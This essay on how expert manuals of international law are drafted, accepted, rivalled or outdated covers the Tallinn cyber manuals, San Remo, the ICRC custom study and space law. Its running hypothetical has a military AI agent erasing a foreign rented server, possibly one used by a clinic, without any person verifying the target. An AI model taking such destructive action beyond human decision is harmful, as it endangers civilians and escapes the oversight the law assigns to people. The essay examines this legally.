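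The experts started from Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. The United States has not joined the Protocol, so they could state a rule for all states only if they thought the definition was also customary law. They also had to decide whether malicious code, which releases no physical force, could be violent. Poison gas releases none either, yet its use is undoubtedly an attack, so they concluded that an act's consequences can make it violent. Their rule, number 30 in 2013 and 92 in 2017, defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, which clearly includes hacking a dam to flood a village.

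The case of the army's AI agent that erases a rented server abroad is harder, even during an armed conflict. Nobody is hurt and the server's components are intact, but it no longer works. Some experts thought that loss of functionality was not damage. Most thought it was if repairing the machine required replacing physical components. This majority disagreed about a machine that needs only a new copy of its operating system. Some went further and held that it makes no difference how an object stops working. The erased server therefore counts as damaged only under the tests that are wider than physical replacement.

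The agent might instead leave the server running and delete a town's tax records. The law protects civilian "objects", and most of the experts held that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. They accepted that deleting data can still be an attack if it foreseeably causes physical harm, for example by making a railway's signals fail. A minority objected that, on this view, an army could delete essential civilian records without breaking the rule that protects civilian objects. They thought the severity of the consequences mattered more than whether the target was tangible.

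The rule itself refers only to injury, death, damage and destruction. The argument about functionality is in the commentary below it, and the argument about data is in the commentary on military objectives. Still, the part the experts agreed on unanimously has made it much harder to argue that code can never be a weapon. Schmitt claims that the 2013 experts were the first to draw serious attention to both disputes, and that more states are coming to accept the loss-of-functionality view. If he is right, the commentary may have had more effect than the rule.

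### Authority when the law is uncertain

If state practice is this thin, it isn't obvious why anyone should defer to the experts. Oliver Kessler and Wouter Werner's *Expertise, Uncertainty, and International Law* (2013) considers this problem in a study of the first Tallinn Manual. As Tanodomdej presents their argument, the experts' authority depends on the claims that their findings are impersonal, unaffected by their own preferences, and that these particular people have the skills, experience and positions that justify the public's trust.

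The two claims are hard to reconcile. If the findings are really impersonal, another competent group would have reached the same ones, so the choice of experts should matter little. But if the findings are credible because of the experts' experience, that choice matters a great deal.

The introduction to the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* presents the rules as existing law, not preferred policy. But it also acknowledges that the experts' conclusions about custom ultimately rest on their "professional knowledge, experience, and expertise", and that it would be an exaggeration to call every statement in the book an incontrovertible restatement. The introduction to the second edition omits this last caveat.

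Tanodomdej gives an example of personal judgment from the second edition. Rule 69 treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. This test leaves much open, so the experts added eight factors to consider: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, how measurable the effects are, military character, state involvement, and whether the law presumes such conduct to be legal. Tanodomdej traces these factors to an article that Schmitt published in 1999, and finds that neither the article nor the manuals support them with hard evidence from state practice or accepted law. Some also fit cyber operations poorly. For example, a denial-of-service attack paralyses a system by flooding it with requests but never enters it, so invasiveness is a poor measure of how serious the attack is.

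In the experts' defence, the factors are meant to help states predict how others will judge an operation. A prediction doesn't need the same proof as a legal rule, but it does need some evidence about how states behave. Tanodomdej thinks it would be unfair to call the manuals neo-colonial, but asks for a transparent selection process. It would also help if manuals included the source of each test, and if someone other than the test's inventor defended it before the group. Schmitt himself lists groupthink and domination by one or more individuals among the ways expert groups fail, though he does not apply this to the Tallinn projects.

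### How one group on space law became two

A group can also fail before it has agreed on anything. In 2016 McGill University in Montreal and the University of Adelaide launched a joint manual on military uses of outer space (MILAMOS). McGill announced that it would set out rules for peacetime, periods of tension and armed conflict, but Adelaide's project description, in the South Australian Space Industry Centre's *Organisation Overview*, promised to clarify the law on military activities in space, "in particular armed conflict". More than 30 experts, including Schmitt, attended the first substantive meeting in Adelaide in February 2017, according to the University of Exeter's *First meeting of MILAMOS project on international law*.

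Fourteen months later, Adelaide announced a different project, the Woomera Manual, with Exeter, Nebraska and UNSW Canberra. McGill continued with MILAMOS. Schmitt, who left with the Woomera group, explains that some members, including him, felt that others were "insufficiently objective". He presents the dispute as the paradigmatic example of how experts can be biased, but doesn't say which legal questions the members disagreed about.

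McGill does not answer him in its published accounts. It wrote in 2021 that the project had progressed steadily according to plan, and did not mention a split. It also said it had presented MILAMOS to supporters and funders as a peacetime manual, which is hard to reconcile with its own 2016 announcement. Jakhu and Freeland do explain that they left out the law of armed conflict because they wanted to show how existing law restrains actions that might start a war.

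The public record therefore contains only one side's explanation, but it suggests that the two groups wanted different books. The University of Adelaide's *Conflict in outer space will happen* (2018) announced the new manual, while the McGill Manual opens with "Conflict in outer space is not inevitable." A lawyer who expects a war in space will want rules on which satellites an armed force may attack, but one who hopes to prevent it may worry that such rules make the war seem normal. Each could sincerely believe that the other was letting policy decide what the law is.

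The projects also had different partners. McGill worked with institutions in Beijing, St Petersburg and New Delhi, and its editorial committee had members from China, Russia and the United States. The four universities behind Woomera were in Australia, Britain and the United States. SpaceWatch.Global (2022) reported that the McGill Manual appeared in July 2022 after a process with more than 80 participants. The Woomera Manual followed in 2024, and 28 core experts and five associates wrote its 48 rules. Both groups say their manuals state existing law.

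The Australian Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2019) records a grant of 120,000 Australian dollars for Adelaide, approved in May 2016. It lists the recipient as the Woomera Manual Project, "previously known as" MILAMOS, although a project called MILAMOS was still running in Montreal.

Writing down the scope before inviting the experts might have prevented some of this. McGill's procedure for disagreements was to seek consensus and, failing that, to record majority and minority views. That works only if the experts accept that their colleagues are trying to describe the law. A group on AI agents could face the same trouble if some members want rules for using agents in war and others hope to keep agents out of war.

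## How some manuals won acceptance from states

### What counts as acceptance

A published manual's influence depends on governments. A government accepts a rule when it treats the rule as law that binds it, which is a bigger step than keeping the manual for reference. Governments usually accept rules one at a time, so a state can adopt nearly all of a manual and still reject the one rule that would stop it from doing something it wants to do.

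States show acceptance of a manual most clearly when they put its rules in a treaty, because a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Lijnzaad could think of no recent expert manual that had become a treaty. She suspects that a good manual makes a treaty less likely, since governments feel less urgency once they have usable rules.

More often, governments copy a rule from an expert manual into a national military manual, which contains a state's instructions to its own forces, approved by its highest political and military authorities. Courts occasionally cite expert manuals too. Israel's Supreme Court, for example, considered a 2006 manual on armed conflicts that are not between states when it ruled on targeted killings. A citation shows that the judges found the manual useful, but the country's foreign ministry may still disagree with it.

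National positions, in which states publish their views on how international law applies to cyber activities, are the most direct evidence of acceptance when they address a particular rule. Attendance at a training course is the weakest, since an official can study a manual and still reject its conclusions. Some influence leaves no public trace. In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Schmitt says that *Tallinn Manual 2.0* appears to have had even more effect behind the scenes than in public, though he admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

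### The Oxford Manual and the Hague Regulations

In 1874 delegates from fifteen European states met in Brussels and drew up a declaration on the laws of land war, but the states never ratified it. The Institute of International Law, then a new private association of scholars, studied the text and in 1880 adopted its own manual at Oxford. It offered the manual to governments as a basis for their national laws rather than ask for a treaty, which it thought might be premature.

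Nineteen years later, at the Hague peace conference of 1899, states did adopt a convention on land war, with detailed regulations attached. A second conference revised the regulations in 1907. According to Schmitt's Lieber Institute essay, the Oxford Manual and the Brussels Declaration together "heavily influenced" them. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, held that the regulations had become customary law, and the International Court of Justice later agreed. Some rules that private scholars had written down in 1880 therefore came to bind even states that had never joined the Hague conventions.

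It is hard to say how much the manual contributed to this. The Russian circular that proposed the agenda for the 1899 conference called for a revision of the Brussels Declaration and did not mention the Oxford manual. The manual and the Declaration also overlap heavily. Both state, in nearly the same words, that armies do not have unlimited freedom in how they injure the enemy. The Hague Regulations repeat this rule, but the wording alone does not show which text it came from. The manual probably helped to keep the Brussels rules in circulation and showed that lawyers from different countries could agree on them. But governments had negotiated the Declaration themselves, so the Hague conference might well have produced similar regulations without the Institute.

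The Nuremberg judgment also casts some doubt on the Institute's assurance that it had not tried to innovate. The judges said the Hague rules "undoubtedly represented an advance over existing international law" when states adopted them, and had become custom by 1939. If the rules were ahead of the law in 1907, some of those in the 1880 manual were probably ahead of the law in 1880.

### The San Remo Manual in national military manuals

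There is much better evidence that the San Remo Manual changed what a government wrote. British officials began drafting a new military manual in 1979, and the Ministry of Defence published it in 2004 as *The Joint Service Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict*. According to its preface, naval lawyers wrote several drafts of the chapter on maritime warfare, but the ministry eventually rejected them in favour of a text "based substantially" on San Remo. Since the ministry already had other drafts, the chapter's similarity to San Remo is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

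The ministry adopted the manual with changes. San Remo lists acts that may expose a neutral merchant ship to attack, such as running a blockade and refusing to stop, but its text is unclear on whether the act is enough by itself. The British version also requires the ship to meet the general definition of a military objective, which means that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Four authors, including an Oxford professor and two naval officers, settled the final chapter.

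The preface also limits the chapter's use as proof of what Britain accepts as law. The manual represents the United Kingdom's interpretation, but it "does not commit Her Majesty's Government to any particular interpretation of the law". A government can evidently train its navy on a rule and still argue against it later.

Schmitt reports that Canada's military manual also relies heavily on San Remo, and that Denmark's cites it repeatedly. Lijnzaad adds Germany and the United States to the countries that drew on it. One reason may be that most of the participants came from governments, so the manual may have expressed views that defence ministries already held. About a third were academics, and the rest were government personnel attending in a personal capacity. William Fenrick of Canada's defence department wrote the report that the group worked from when it decided which ships are lawful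 targets, so Canada was partly adopting its own lawyer's work when it later relied on the manual.

Investigators have also used the manual to judge a state's conduct. On 31 May 2010 Israeli forces boarded a flotilla that was trying to reach Gaza through a naval blockade, and killed nine people. Two United Nations inquiries drew on San Remo's rule that a blockade is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A fact-finding mission of the Human Rights Council considered the blockade together with the closure of Gaza's land crossings and found the blockade unlawful. A panel set up by the Secretary-General assessed the blockade separately and found it lawful. Neither inquiry could bind a state, but both treated a private text as a guide to the law.

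### Did San Remo restate the law or develop it?

The introductory note to the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* calls it a contemporary restatement of the law, but says that a few provisions might be progressive developments. Lijnzaad's chapter *The San Remo Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2022) asks whether the drafters were restating the law or developing it, and questions their reasons for making a restatement.

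Her later article separates what the drafters intend from the effect their text has. Experts may sincerely mean to describe existing law, but their text can still change it. A clear written rule is easy to find and follow, so navies begin to act on it, their practice becomes more uniform, and governments may come to regard the rule as binding. Lijnzaad describes such rules as "slipping into" customary law. If this is right, a rule that went beyond the law in 1994 could accurately describe it today, partly because the manual included it.

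The rules on attacking merchant ships are a likely example. Under the older law of naval warfare, navies were mainly allowed to stop and capture merchant ships, and sinking one that refused to stop was a last resort. In the two world wars, navies sank merchant ships on a huge scale. Additional Protocol I set modern limits on attacks in 1977, but these mostly did not apply to war at sea unless it affected civilians on land. The San Remo experts nevertheless applied the protocol's definition of a military objective to ships, hoping to protect civilian navigation.

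Stephens and Zeith, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argue that this may have had the opposite effect. If key parts of the older law were still in force after the Second World War, the experts gave navies wider grounds for attacking merchant ships than that law had allowed. Many states have since taken the same approach in their military manuals, often citing the San Remo Manual. On this point the manual seems to have developed the law, or at least settled an open question in a way that states then found convenient to repeat.

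Heintschel von Heinegg writes in *The Current State of the Law of Naval Warfare* that many provisions of the San Remo Manual were compromises within the group that drafted it and may be far from perfect, but that the manual still met with widespread approval. Navies had been working with treaties from 1907, so even an imperfect modern text was a great improvement.

### Sovereignty as a rule in cyberspace

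The Tallinn Manuals were tested more publicly, in a dispute over whether a state breaks international law merely by interfering with computers in another country. All governments agree that states are sovereign, but they disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break, or only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

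*Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats sovereignty as a rule. Rule 4 forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts generally agreed that an operation does so if it causes physical damage, disables equipment, or interferes with functions that belong to government, such as holding elections. They could not agree on whether less harmful intrusions also violate sovereignty.

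The United Kingdom rejected this in May 2018. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental but was not persuaded that it creates a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. He said the British position was that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law".

Suppose an army's AI agent erases a rented server abroad in peacetime. Under Rule 4, the country where the server stands has a good claim, because the server no longer works. On the British view, that country would have to show that the army was coercing it over something it is entitled to decide, such as its foreign policy. Erasing a server rented by a criminal would hardly amount to such coercion.

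The main disagreement is over whether a general rule automatically covers a new kind of activity, or does so only once states have shown that they accept the extension. Defenders of Rule 4 can cite the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters without consent. They see no reason to treat computers differently. Sceptics can reply that states constantly enter each other's networks to spy and that the victims rarely call it illegal, which suggests to them that governments have not accepted a general ban on entry.

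The British view has attracted little open support. The Netherlands and France endorsed sovereignty as a rule in 2019, followed by Finland in 2020, Germany in 2021 and Canada in 2022. Schmitt calls the British view an outlier, and his Lieber Institute essay treats these endorsements as the best example of a manual leading states to acknowledge a rule. But the United States has avoided a clear commitment. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian consultancy, quotes Liis Vihul, a lawyer and former managing editor of the Tallinn Manuals, as saying that states remain divided and that "for some, ambiguity preserves flexibility".

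Nobody appears to keep an authoritative count of the states that accept the rule. Thirty-seven states have published national positions. Britain's rejects the rule, so at most 36 states can have accepted it in a position of their own, and the real number is lower because some positions are guarded or silent on it. The African Union's common position of 2024, which the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law* lists alongside the national ones, adds the collective support of African states.

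States that accept the rule also disagree about what breaks it. The African Union treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another as unlawful, however little harm it does, and France's position is almost as strict. Some governments also mean something different by sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) describes how Russia and China invoke it to justify strict national control of digital infrastructure, while Western states favour an open global internet. A Chinese endorsement of "cyber sovereignty" therefore does little to show that China accepts Rule 4 as the Tallinn experts understood it.

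### Consultation, courses and a choice of answers

The leaders of the Tallinn Manual project worked hard to win governments' acceptance. For the second edition, the Dutch foreign ministry convened a series of meetings, known as the Hague Process, where they discussed draft rules and commentary with representatives of more than 50 states and international organisations. Schmitt says they adjusted the text in many cases to accommodate the feedback.

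A government that has seen a draft and corrected it has fewer reasons to attack the published book. It may also know things about state practice that scholars have missed. But the drafters may change a rule because a government dislikes it, when a restatement should change only if the government offers evidence or a better legal argument. Schmitt doesn't say which passages changed or at whose request, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

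After publication, the Netherlands started week-long courses around the world for government officials. The idea came from Switzerland, which had sponsored training on the Air and Missile Warfare Manual. Members of the expert group taught the first courses. According to Schmitt, they set out the interpretations a state could choose from in line with its national interests, and did not promote particular findings. Canada, Singapore and Australia now also help fund such training.

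The courses probably had more influence than that neutral approach suggests. Most government legal advisers cover several subjects at once, and a small foreign ministry may have nobody who knows cyber law. An official who learns the subject from one book will tend to adopt its questions and categories, even when choosing a minority view.

The range of views in the commentary also made the manual easy to cite, but it makes each citation weaker evidence of acceptance. If one government cites the manual for the majority view of a rule and another cites it for the minority view, they have not accepted the same version of the rule. Anyone counting citations has to check which view each government cited.

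### Did the Tallinn Manuals change states' minds?

Schmitt thinks timing may have mattered most. When work on the first manual began in 2009, there was almost no serious scholarship on how international law applied to cyber operations, so the manual had little competition. Governments were also trying to make sense of the cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

States also faced other pressure to form a view. In 2015 the UN General Assembly welcomed the conclusion that international law applies to states' use of information technology. The lawyer Ágnes Kasper recalls, in remarks published by the Council of Europe, that the main question then became how the law applies, and that states were repeatedly invited to share their views. Most national positions came later. Delerue dates Poland's to December 2022, Ireland's and Costa Rica's to July 2023, and Austria's to April 2024.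 These positions followed the manuals, but they also followed the UN's invitations and years of serious cyber incidents.

The best evidence of the manuals' influence is what governments wrote. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it generally endorsed Rule 4 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, but it was not a neutral reader, since it had also hosted the consultations and started the training. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) says that it reflects the views of many states and of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It also names three academic projects, including the Tallinn Manual, which shows that the manual had some influence but not how much.

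On sovereignty, governments could draw on older law, and several adopted wider versions of the rule than the experts had agreed on. France and the African Union cannot simply have copied their answers from the manual. The manual much more likely shaped the question they were answering. Lijnzaad observes that expert manuals become "the norm to argue against", and Britain's 2018 speech fits this description because it denied the existence of a rule that the manual had stated a year earlier. Without the manual, many states would probably still have concluded that sovereignty protects their networks, but they might have taken longer and would have had less shared vocabulary for disagreeing about it.

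### National positions and their uncertain weight

Only 37 states, about 19 per cent of the 193 UN members, had published a position by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Most of the 37 are in the global North.

NATO countries are especially well represented. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports a survey that found individual positions from 17 of NATO's 32 members in early 2026, compared with about 20 of the other 161 UN members. These figures exclude the 2024 joint statements by the African Union and the European Union, through which many more governments have commented on the law.

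CCDCOE, the centre in Tallinn that convened the manuals, has also helped states to write their positions. In 2025, with the University of Exeter, it produced the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, which draws on regional roundtables with 46 states. This help is useful, especially for countries with few specialists, but it means that when a new position resembles the manual, the two texts may not be independent evidence of what the law is.

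Even a clear national position has an uncertain legal effect. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports a 2026 study by Kubo Mačák, a law professor at Exeter who co-wrote the handbook and spoke with representatives of almost 50 states. Mačák concludes that these positions can help interpret treaties and identify customary law, but that their precise weight is unsettled. He considers them more than policy statements because they contain legal reasoning.

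The uncertainty matters most for custom. *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities* sees little reason to doubt that many published positions count as acceptance of a rule as law. These positions are much weaker evidence of practice, since a government can declare that intrusions violate sovereignty while its intelligence service secretly carries them out. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024) says only that national positions may contribute to the emergence of new custom.

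Mačák mainly recommends that states say in the position what legal significance they intend it to have. A government could write, for instance, that one paragraph states what it believes the law already requires and that another is a proposal. He also suggests that states discuss the question in international forums, and that the International Law Commission or the International Court of Justice might eventually clarify it. One such forum is the UN's new Global Mechanism on the security of information technology, which held its first substantive meeting in July 2026 and discussed international law there.

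In *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future of international law*, an account of the same study, Maddern (2026) points out that states without a position have no equivalent way to explain their silence. Other governments might take that silence for agreement when the real reason is a shortage of lawyers or a wish to keep options open. Silence alone does not meet the International Law Commission's test for acceptance. A lawyer who wants to prove that Rule 4 binds every state therefore needs more than the published positions, because 156 UN members have yet to issue one.

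## How manuals have been refused, rivalled or outdated

Most governments that dislike an expert text ignore it, so their reasons are hard to study. The United States, however, explained its objections at length after the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Customary International Humanitarian Law* in 2005. This study, by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, has 161 numbered rules with commentary, much like a manual.

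### The Red Cross study and its evidence

The ICRC began its study of customary international humanitarian law (IHL) with a stronger mandate than the San Remo or Tallinn groups had. Milanovic and Sivakumaran (2022), in *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study*, trace the study to a meeting of government experts in January 1995 and a resolution later that year of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where states vote alongside the Red Cross societies. Researchers covered fifty countries in detail, and ICRC staff gathered laws and military manuals from others. The work took nearly ten years and involved more than 150 experts. The study sets out the rules in its first volume and the evidence for them in its second.

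The United States had a particular reason to read the text closely. Recognizing rules as customary law too easily would impose on it obligations from Additional Protocol I, which the US government had declined to join.

In November 2006 the legal adviser of the US State Department and the general counsel of the Defense Department sent the ICRC their criticisms of its law of war study, and the ICRC's journal later printed them. Bellinger and Haynes (2007), in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, welcomed the effort to collect so much material but objected to how the study used it. They thought it relied too much on military manuals and UN resolutions, and too little on what armed forces had done in combat. They also criticised it for giving weight to statements by private organisations and the ICRC itself, which are not state practice. And they thought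 it was too quick to treat a manual's instructions as evidence that the state felt legally bound, when the state might only have been following a policy. The US military's press service, in Garamone (2007), *DoD, State Department Criticize Red Cross Law of War Study*, summed up the lawyers' view by describing the study as noble but flawed in execution.

Bellinger and Haynes tested the rules on relief workers, damage to the environment, exploding bullets, and the right of any state's courts to try war crimes. They called these four a fair cross-section and warned that they might find more problems in other rules. Academic reviewers had doubts about some of the same rules. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, considered the rule on exploding bullets more of an "ICRC agenda item" than a statement of custom.

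The study's environmental rule forbids methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature. The study acknowledged that the United States appeared to be a persistent objector, and that France and Britain objected to applying the rule to nuclear weapons. It still held that the rule existed, with these states partly exempt. The US lawyers replied that nuclear-armed states are among those that such a rule affects most, so their opposition is a reason to doubt that a general rule had formed. The objections can therefore exempt only these three states or prevent a general rule from forming, depending on how much weight their practice is given.

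Henckaerts had already defended the method in a 2006 exchange with the law professor Kenneth Anderson. He justified looking at both what states do in war and what they say about how to fight, as Opinio Juris reports in *Jean-Marie Henckaerts Responds to Ken Anderson on ICRC Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2006). He had good reason to, because if only conduct in combat counted, every massacre would weaken the rule against massacres, even when the government responsible denied it or put the soldiers on trial. Henckaerts answered the US letter in 2007 and added that the authors had used ICRC statements to reinforce conclusions, not to establish them.

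In its later work on custom, the International Law Commission accepts that words can count as practice, as Henckaerts argued. But it also expects lawyers to check whether the states most involved in an activity have taken part in the practice, which was the point of one of the main American complaints.

### Courts used it anyway

The study became very influential despite the criticism. Milanovic and Sivakumaran collected citations to it by governments, courts and other bodies. They conclude that decision-makers increasingly treat a rule as customary "simply on the basis that the Study says so", and they expect the study's authority to grow. By July 2021 Google Scholar listed 1,876 citations to the study, more than twice as many as for the ICRC's standard commentary on the Additional Protocols.

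Governments have cited it when it supported their position. Belgium cited it against Senegal at the International Court of Justice, and Greece did so in a case between Germany and Italy. Azerbaijan cited it in several letters to the United Nations, and Armenia did the same in October 2020, while the two countries were at war. Britain's delegate told the UN General Assembly's legal committee in 2008 that the rules volume sometimes "jumped too quickly to the conclusion" that something was law, but praised the second volume as a valuable research tool.

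Publishing the evidence probably did a lot to protect the study. The German scholar Michael Bothe wrote that "the reader does not have to trust the authors", because anyone can check how they reached a conclusion. Judges, however, seem to have trusted the authors, accepting rules because they are in the study. Frequent citation is therefore poor evidence that the Americans were wrong about any particular rule. The United States has not changed its position, and was still recording its reservations in comments that the Commission published in 2022.

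### The guidance on direct participation in hostilities

Four years after the study, the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance* on direct participation in hostilities. Some of the experts who had helped with the text no longer supported it. Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaty does not define direct participation. To clarify the term, the ICRC and the Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre, held meetings of about forty to fifty military, government and academic experts between 2003 and 2008. Nils Melzer, then an ICRC legal adviser, wrote the resulting guidance.

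The experts largely accepted the guidance's three-part test. An act is direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and the person means it to help one side against the other. They disagreed much more about members of organised armed groups. Under the guidance, an armed force may attack such members at any time only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning their lasting job is to fight. A rebel group's cook would therefore remain a civilian. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected that a government army's cook is a lawful target, so the test favours the rebels.

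The fiercest dispute concerned a section on how much force an attacker may use against a lawful target. The guidance limits force to what is actually necessary in the circumstances, so soldiers might have to capture a lone, unarmed fighter rather than kill him if they can easily do so. Parks called this section legally incorrect and argued that the ICRC had no mandate to include it, since the project was supposed to define who could be attacked. Melzer replied that the limit followed from the old principles of military necessity and humanity and did not require soldiers to take extra risks.

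Schmitt, one of the experts, reported that a significant number of them asked the ICRC to remove their names because readers might take a name as support for the text. The ICRC then published the guidance without listing any participants. It openly presented the guidance as its own position, not as a consensus or majority opinion of the experts, but readers had no way to judge how much expert support any passage had.

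Others have used the text selectively. The first Tallinn group generally agreed with the three-part test but was divided over continuous combat function. Germany's federal prosecutor relied on that concept in 2013 when closing an investigation into a US drone strike in Pakistan that had killed a German citizen. In its law of war manual, the US Defense Department accepts that parts of the guidance reflect customary law but rejects significant other parts. The sections that most experts could accept have therefore been used more widely than the section that led some of them to leave.

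### Eleven cyber incidents

A manual can also fail because states ignore its rules without disputing them. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany (2018) tested for this in eleven case studies of cyber operations that took place after the first Tallinn Manual came out. Efrony had been the Israeli military's chief legal officer, and Shany is a professor of international law. Their cases include the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of emails from the US Democratic National Committee, and the WannaCry and NotPetya malware of 2017.

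Victims in these cases often named the state they held responsible but rarely said which rule of international law it had broken. President Obama called the Sony attack "cyber-vandalism", and the United States answered with sanctions on North Korea. After the Democratic Party hack, it expelled 35 Russian officials and accused Russia of violating norms of behaviour, a phrase that leaves open whether Russia had broken any law. Efrony and Shany conclude that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that some states were more interested in legal certainty than others. They thought governments treated international law as optional and kept a separate way of responding that involved no legal claims. But they expected that a growing need to respond jointly to attacks might make the rules more attractive.

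However, a government may stay silent about the law without thinking that the Tallinn experts misstated it. It may be unsure who attacked it, or may want to keep the option of doing the same thing to someone else. The cases are also an unusual sample, because governments keep most cyber operations secret.

Later national positions weaken the finding, especially on legal certainty. Thailand published its position in July 2025, joining 31 other states and two regional groups, according to UNIDIR's *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace*. The total has since reached 37. New Zealand and South Korea released positions at about the same time, and CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* notes that all three documents discuss sovereignty, due diligence and the use of force in detail. Governments that wanted to keep the law vague would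 be unlikely to publish such detailed positions.

But national positions are written in advance and in the abstract, while Efrony and Shany studied what governments said just after being hacked. Their study would need repeating with newer incidents, though there are some signs of change. In February 2020, Georgia accused Russia of a cyber attack that had disabled thousands of websites, and complained that the attack infringed its sovereignty. However, a state that complains about sovereignty may mean a specific legal rule or a general political grievance. Britain had used similar language about NotPetya in February 2018, three months before its Attorney General denied that sovereignty was a separate rule in cyberspace.

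### Objections from Moscow and Beijing

Russia and China objected partly to the origins of the Tallinn Manuals. NATO CCDCOE emphasises that the second edition represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the Centre or any state. A Russian official could still point to the NATO and US military observers, and to the absence of Russian and Chinese experts from the first group. In 2013 Russian officials reportedly complained that the manual helped to legitimise cyber war while Russia was trying to keep war out of cyberspace altogether.

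China made a similar argument to a UN working group in 2019. It urged caution in applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace and wrote that states should not recognise the lawfulness of cyber war "under any circumstance". In comments to the same group in 2020, Russia argued that international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that information technology does not currently meet the definition of a weapon. Both governments were objecting to the assumption behind the Tallinn Manual as a whole, that lawyers should already be working out how to fight lawfully with computers, rather than to the wording of particular rules.

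The usual answer is that rules for war do not make a war lawful. The preamble to Additional Protocol I denies that the treaty authorises aggression, and nobody thinks the Geneva Conventions encourage states to take prisoners. This answer eventually had some success in 2021, when a UN group of governmental experts from 25 countries, including Russia and China, noted that international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. The group added that recalling the law's principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Russia and China could accept a short statement from a body in which they had a veto, but it settled far less than a manual does.

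The two countries also promoted a text of their own, a code of conduct for information security that they and several Central Asian states proposed at the United Nations in 2011 and again in 2015. It included a duty to cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", and Western critics feared governments would use that duty against dissidents. Each side therefore suspected the other of using legal language to promote its own policy.

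The wider membership of the second Tallinn group helped a little. Zhixiong Huang of Wuhan University joined it, and later wrote with Yaohui Ying, from a Chinese perspective, about how the principle of distinction applies in cyberspace. Chinese scholars can evidently debate the same questions as the Tallinn experts without accepting the manual's authority. But Huang served in a personal capacity, so he could not deliver the Chinese government's approval and should not have been expected to.

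### A second manual on naval warfare

A manual may also lose authority when other experts publish a competing one. For nearly thirty years the San Remo Manual was the only modern manual on war at sea, and navy lawyers could cite it without explaining the choice. The Newport Manual, published by the US Naval War College's Stockton Center in 2023, openly disagrees with it on several points. One is San Remo's rule on harm to civilians from a blockade, which both UN inquiries into the Gaza flotilla had used. Another is the protection of the marine environment, where the Newport Manual describes two San Remo provisions as aspirations with no basis in treaty or custom.

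Much of the disagreement is about the San Remo experts' use of Additional Protocol I. Many lawyers at the time expected nearly every state to join the Protocol, but the United States never did. A lawyer defending a blockade can now cite the Newport Manual while the other side cites San Remo, and a judge will have to look at the evidence behind both.

The San Remo institute began updating its manual in 2019, but the pandemic interrupted the work in 2020, and a lack of money interrupted it again in 2023. The work has since resumed with Norwegian Red Cross funding and a leading role for the ICRC. Meanwhile, the Newport Manual reached its second edition in 2025.

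### Law with a date on it

Even a manual that everyone respected on publication will go out of date. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, a reply to Efrony and Shany, quotes a description of the first Tallinn group's task: "In June 2012, 'what is the law today?'" The second edition largely kept that group's rules on armed conflict. If states now take a different view, the experts may still have been right about the law in 2012, but a lawyer advising an army today needs to know the current law.

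The Tallinn experts, for example, disagreed about what counts as an "attack". Scholars had argued for years that destroying data may count as one. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that several states have adopted this view only recently. Ukraine has chosen a narrower view that covers physical damage and any loss of function serious enough to require new components. A reader who relied on the Tallinn commentary alone would not know that governments had begun to take positions on the question.

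Technical work can also make a manual outdated. The Tallinn experts thought armed forces should make their medical computers identifiable, for instance by electronic markings, but no common marking existed. The ICRC is now developing a "digital emblem" for this purpose, and the Tallinn centre tested it in a 2025 exercise. An attacker must be able to check for the emblem without being detected. Liivoja warns that, like the physical red cross, it could lawfully protect only some medical systems, so attacking a hospital computer without the emblem may still be unlawful.

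AI affects the manual less visibly, because many of its rules describe a person making a decision. The rule on verifying targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon" a cyber attack. Another rule requires the people involved to cancel an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. In the example of the army's agent, the officer decided to stop an intrusion and may never have heard of the rented server before the agent erased it. Switching the agent on could count as deciding on the attack, but there was no particular target to verify at that moment. If the agent detects halfway through that a clinic also uses the server, that information may never reach a person.

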